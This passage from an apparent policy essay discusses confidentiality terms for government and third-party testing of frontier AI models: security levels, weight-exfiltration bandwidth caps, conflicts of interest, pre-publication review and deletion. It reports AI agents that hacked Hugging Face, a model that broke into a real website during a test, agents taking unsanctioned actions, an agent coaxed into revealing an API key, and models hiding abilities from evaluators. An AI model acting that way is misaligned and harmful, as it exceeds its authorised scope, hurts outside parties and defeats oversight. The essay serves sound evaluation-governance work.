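METR, the research group that later investigated the Hugging Face attack, has described working under such terms. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. The two sides informally understood that the review was for confidentiality, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

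METR had more freedom in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and information about how the company used and monitored them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose but had no right to approve the report itself. They saw a draft one week before the planned publication date.

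### How secure an assessor should be

A developer that wants proof of an assessor's security needs a standard to measure it against. The best-known one comes from the American research organization RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
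| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Leading spy agency on a routine operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Leading spy agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND expected level 5 to take years to reach, probably with help from national security agencies. In February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework recommended RAND levels for models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic put its own standard, ASL-3, into effect that May. It was meant to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most capable governments or the most sophisticated insiders. That made it roughly comparable to RAND's level 3, with weaker protection against insiders.

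Attackers can now do more with the budgets in RAND's scale than they could in 2024, because they can use AI agents for some of the work. In May 2026, attackers who may have wanted access to advanced models used agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems. They also tried to trick METR's staff into giving up passwords.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes background checks for new staff and six levels of confidentiality. Each unreleased model gets an animal code name, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. METR also had a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor had reviewed the design of its security controls.

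A month after METR published that description, an attacker stole one of its API keys, the codes that let a program use a developer's models. METR (2026) explains that a researcher had put the key on a personal cloud server, which ran an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off its login check. The attacker asked an AI agent on the server to reveal the key, then used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks. Heavy use was normal during METR's tests, and the credits were free, so METR got no warning from a bill or spending limit.

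The stolen key worked only with public models. A key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been much more dangerous, even without access to the weights. During the attacks in May, METR also found that it had accidentally put some sensitive model transcripts in a database that outsiders could in principle reach through a bug, though it believes nobody took them. These incidents suggest that a developer should ask an assessor not only which certificates it holds but also how it stores its keys and who watches for unusual use.

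Even if a developer could fairly demand more security from an agency than it has itself, the benefit for model weights may be small. In the earlier example, an agency that spent heavily to cut its own yearly risk from 2% to 0.5% would lower the combined risk only from 6.9% to about 5.5%. Keeping the weights off the agency's computers would lower it to 5%, probably at much lower cost.

A stricter demand makes more sense for documents, because an assessor may hold several developers' files in one place and a developer can't monitor the assessor's network as it monitors its own. But a company that keeps its safeguard designs at level 3 and won't share them with anyone below level 5 is probably looking for a reason to refuse.

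### A hypothetical 30-day test

Suppose a developer agrees to let CAISI test an unreleased model for 30 days, the longest access period in Executive Order 14409. The model has one trillion parameters (weights). CAISI wants a version without safeguards, the designs of the safeguards, and a way to measure the model's activations.

One way to judge a developer's demand is to ask whether the developer would still make it if the model tested well. A developer wants its weights protected whatever the results, but it has much more reason to want a veto over the report when the results are bad.

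#### Where the weights stay

The developer would almost certainly want to keep the weights on its own servers and limit how much data can leave them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying all of it out in 30 days takes about 3.1 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. Capping all outgoing data below that rate prevents a full copy over the network during a 30-day test.

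The cap needs a margin because a thief could compress the weights to half a byte each and then steal them at only about 1.5 megabits per second, or at half that rate with 60 days of access. With a cap of 0.1 megabits per second, a thief could take at most 32 gigabytes in 30 days, about 3% of the original file. But the cap does very little to protect documents, since a 50-kilobyte description of a safeguard would get out in four seconds.

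The same cap allows about a gigabyte of text a day, so it would hardly affect a tester who reads the model's answers, but it would seriously hinder one who studies its activations. If the model had 100 layers, each with 16,000 activations stored at two bytes, a single token would produce 3.2 megabytes. Sending the activations for a 1,000-token prompt to CAISI would take about three days. The developer should therefore let CAISI analyze the activations on the developer's own servers and send out only the results. Otherwise the cap, though a reasonable security measure, would prevent CAISI from finding abilities the model hides.

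Keeping the weights also gives the developer some control over the test results, since it could read the questions or run a more cautious version of the model. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing the test. A secure enclave could do this, or CAISI could accept the developer's written promise not to look at the test or interfere with it, then check a sample of the results against the released model.

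#### Who is cleared

The developer would want a list of everyone with access, and CAISI could reasonably provide one. Each person on the list could have access only to what their task requires, so that someone testing for help with cyberattacks doesn't receive the biological safeguard designs. Charnock and colleagues suggest separating duties in this way and banning wireless connections on devices that don't belong to the company. They also suggest the developer appoint one employee to coordinate the evaluation. This would reduce the number of conversations in which someone could accidentally reveal a secret, but the tester should still be able to interview other staff.

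A right to reject individual testers would go too far, because a company might use it to exclude the person best at breaking safeguards for having embarrassed it before. The developer could instead raise a conflict of interest or a security problem with CAISI, which would make the decision. The EU's rules for appointed experts take a similar approach.

#### Conflicts of interest and later employment

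A tester who owns shares in the developer or hopes to work there has a reason to go easy on it. A tester who leaves for a competitor could take the developer's secrets with them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors own no shares directly in the company they audit, and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. They also recommend a cooling-off period for people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction.

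But few people have the necessary skills. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions instead of leading an audit. For the 30-day test, a developer might ask that anyone who reads its safeguard designs not work on safeguards at a competitor for a year. That seems fair if someone pays the tester for the lost opportunities. A ban on working anywhere in the industry would protect few more secrets and discourage good people from becoming testers.

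The ban should also cover jobs at the developer itself, though the developer is less likely to suggest this. Extending the ban this way makes a favorable result easier to believe, but doesn't protect the company's secrets.

#### Share trading

The FDA chemist who traded on drug approvals shows why the agreement should cover the tester's findings as well as the developer's documents. If the developer or its parent company is publicly traded, no one on the access list should trade those shares until the results are public or no longer matter. The same goes for shares in close competitors and major suppliers, whose prices might move on the same news.

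A US criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own financial interests. The agreement would need to extend similar limits to contractors. It should also cover prediction markets, where people bet on events such as a model's release date. METR warns its staff that even making a forecast in these markets could reveal inside knowledge.

These restrictions give the developer no influence over the result, so CAISI has little reason to resist them. The main difficulty is enforcing them, since a signed promise would not have stopped the chemist, who hid his trades.

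#### Permitted uses

The agreement should state which risks CAISI may test for and ban it from using the model for other government work. OpenAI's contracts allow private evaluators to use its confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. A government can't accept that wording because it tests models on the public's behalf.

The hardest question is whether officials may use the results against the developer. Developers would want to rule this out, especially after the government used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline. But if CAISI found that a model could help someone start a pandemic, a promise not to act on the finding would defeat the purpose of the test.

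Companies handle a similar problem during mergers with "clean teams," which see the other company's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict. Under a similar arrangement, CAISI's testers could give decision-makers their conclusions about a serious danger without handing over the safeguard designs, and would be barred from passing on anything about the developer's business plans.

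The agreement also has to limit what the model may do. In UK AISI's July 2026 tests, the agents had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. In a separate test, the security firm Irregular told OpenAI's models that they were offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The test's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and one model broke into the real site. In response, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees on scope with outside testers, along with internet access, monitoring, passwords and the conditions for stopping a test. These incidents give developers good reason to ask for such rules, though a developer could also use the rules to block realistic tests.

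#### Onward sharing

A developer would want to know which other agencies might see its material. The agreement could name them and require each one to accept the same terms before it receives anything. It could also require CAISI to log every transfer and show the log to the developer.

The developer might ask for a veto over new recipients. That is reasonable for its training recipe, which few other agencies need, but not for a dangerous finding. If the model discovers a flaw in hospital software, CAISI must be able to warn the health department and the software's maker that day and tell the developer afterward. The warning wouldn't need to reveal which model found the flaw.

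#### Ownership of results

Under OpenAI's contract terms, evaluators can keep or receive the right to use their work for research, but OpenAI treats the work as confidential. CAISI should not accept that confidentiality for its own scores. They would probably be agency records under FOIA anyway, and a private agreement can't change what the law requires an agency to release.

The better solution is for the developer to own its model and documents, and for CAISI to own its questions, methods and scores. Each would need a right to use some of the other's material, because the developer needs enough detail about a failed safeguard to repair it, and CAISI needs to quote some of the model's answers in its report.

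The developer should also insist on receiving the test results. Under Executive Order 14409, developers get the results of the classified cyber assessment only "as appropriate" and with no deadline, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. A company could give the government access to its model and learn little about why officials considered it dangerous. CAISI can reasonably keep its test questions private, but the public would be less safe if it didn't tell the developer what weaknesses it found.

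### Review before publication

Developers have good reasons to read a report before publication. An evaluator may not realize that a harmless-looking detail reveals something about a model's design, or may have misunderstood how a safeguard works. METR considers it "very reasonable" for companies to check that a report doesn't accidentally disclose their secrets. Without this check, developers would probably share less, and the evaluator would have less evidence for its conclusions.

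*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, argues that auditors should be independent. When an assessment uses non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication, so outsiders can't tell whether someone softened or withheld a bad finding. Other industries have had recurring problems when companies chose their own auditors. A fee that doesn't depend on the findings helps, but the auditor may still worry about losing future work or access if its report is harsh.

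METR's experience supports that worry. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers provide access and free computing credits, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It has published 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. In the 2026 pilot, METR admitted that its need for good relationships had affected which redactions it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

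Still, the companies have not prevented all criticism. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of part of an Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Its objections included the small sample in a survey about how people used the model. Anthropic's willingness to allow a critical review is encouraging, but it doesn't show what a company would do if the criticism threatened a launch.

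A developer can also influence an investigation's conclusions by limiting what the investigators examine. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events between July 7 and 13 when they investigated the Hugging Face attack, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The limit may have been practical, since many of the key events leading to the attack happened that week. But it meant the investigators could not reach a conclusion about OpenAI's response in the following days, even if they were free to write what they liked.

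A bigger weakness of the pilot was that any company could leave unannounced at any point before it approved its non-public information for the report. If a fifth company had joined, seen its private report and left, readers would not know. A government test with the same rule would tend to produce good published results even if many models did badly.

The pilot handled secrets better than the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation because the companies approved facts instead of conclusions. CAISI could do the same in the 30-day test. Before CAISI wrote the public report, the developer would mark the facts it considers secret and explain why. CAISI would then write its conclusion without using those facts, and the developer would have perhaps ten working days to correct errors. If the developer missed the deadline, CAISI could publish.

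Choosing the facts still gives a developer some influence. METR says companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims. Its report therefore states that, except where noted, the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic gave METR a better basis for judging redactions by sharing both the full and redacted drafts of a risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). CAISI's report should include a similar statement, and the developer should have no power to edit that statement.

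If the two sides disagree about a redaction, a neutral third party should decide. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration, and would record the company's objections so that readers can see how the auditor answered them. Arbitration might take weeks, so CAISI should be able to publish the undisputed parts in the meantime. A reviewer with the relevant scientific knowledge should assess any claim that a passage is dangerous rather than commercially sensitive.

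All this might persuade some developers to stay away, but their positions on review seem negotiable, at least for a report that covers several companies and doesn't compare them. OpenAI required approval of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the same year it accepted an industry report it couldn't veto.

### After a leak and after the test

#### Breach notice

A developer would want to hear about a suspected breach within a day or so, before the assessor knows exactly what happened. That would give the developer time to cancel keys, change a safeguard or delay a launch. CISA took 146 days to write to the chemical plants. UK AISI was much faster in 2026, but it didn't tell OpenAI about the agents' unsanctioned actions until August 3, six days after it stopped the runs and one day before it published its account. OpenAI now wants clearer procedures for reporting incidents.

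The duty to give notice of an incident should apply to both sides. If the developer discovers that its servers have logged CAISI's secret questions, CAISI needs to know before it uses those questions on another model. Neither side should be able to use the notice to keep an incident from the public indefinitely, though a short delay while the developer repairs a flaw is reasonable.

#### Liability

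Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who breach confidentiality face contractual liability and professional penalties. Liability is straightforward for a private contractor, which can buy insurance. A federal agency has less freedom because the Antideficiency Act generally bars agencies from promising to pay more than Congress has given them. CAISI therefore could not sign an open-ended promise to cover the loss of a model, and its annual budget is less than the cost of training one leading model.

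A developer could ask for a fixed maximum payment or seek a special fund from Congress. The right to inspect CAISI's security and to suspend access after a breach might be more useful, because money would not stop a thief from using the weights or compensate the thief's other victims.

Liability can also give the developer control over the tester's verdict. A small contractor would probably remove a disputed sentence rather than face a ruinous lawsuit over it. The agreement should therefore hold the tester liable for careless security or deliberate leaks, but not for an honest conclusion that lowers the company's share price.

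#### Deletion

On day 30, the developer can cancel CAISI's keys, and if the weights never left the developer's servers, there is no copy to delete. Documents are harder to take back, so the developer would want CAISI to promptly return or destroy the safeguard designs it received, including any backups and copies held by contractors, and certify in writing that it had done so.

A developer might also ask CAISI to delete its transcripts, but that would make CAISI's work harder to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep enough evidence for another auditor to reproduce their methods and verify the results. If CAISI destroyed everything, nobody could later discover that it had used a faulty answer key. Developers would lose their best evidence for appealing a bad score, and other auditors could not recheck a good one.

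CAISI may not be free to agree to destroy its records, because the Federal Records Act limits when agencies can do so. The agreement could instead set a different retention period for each kind of material. CAISI might return the safeguard designs after a week, keep the transcripts encrypted and offline for two years, and keep the scores and a description of the method permanently. If a transcript contained working instructions for a weapon, CAISI could remove that passage sooner and record what it removed and why.
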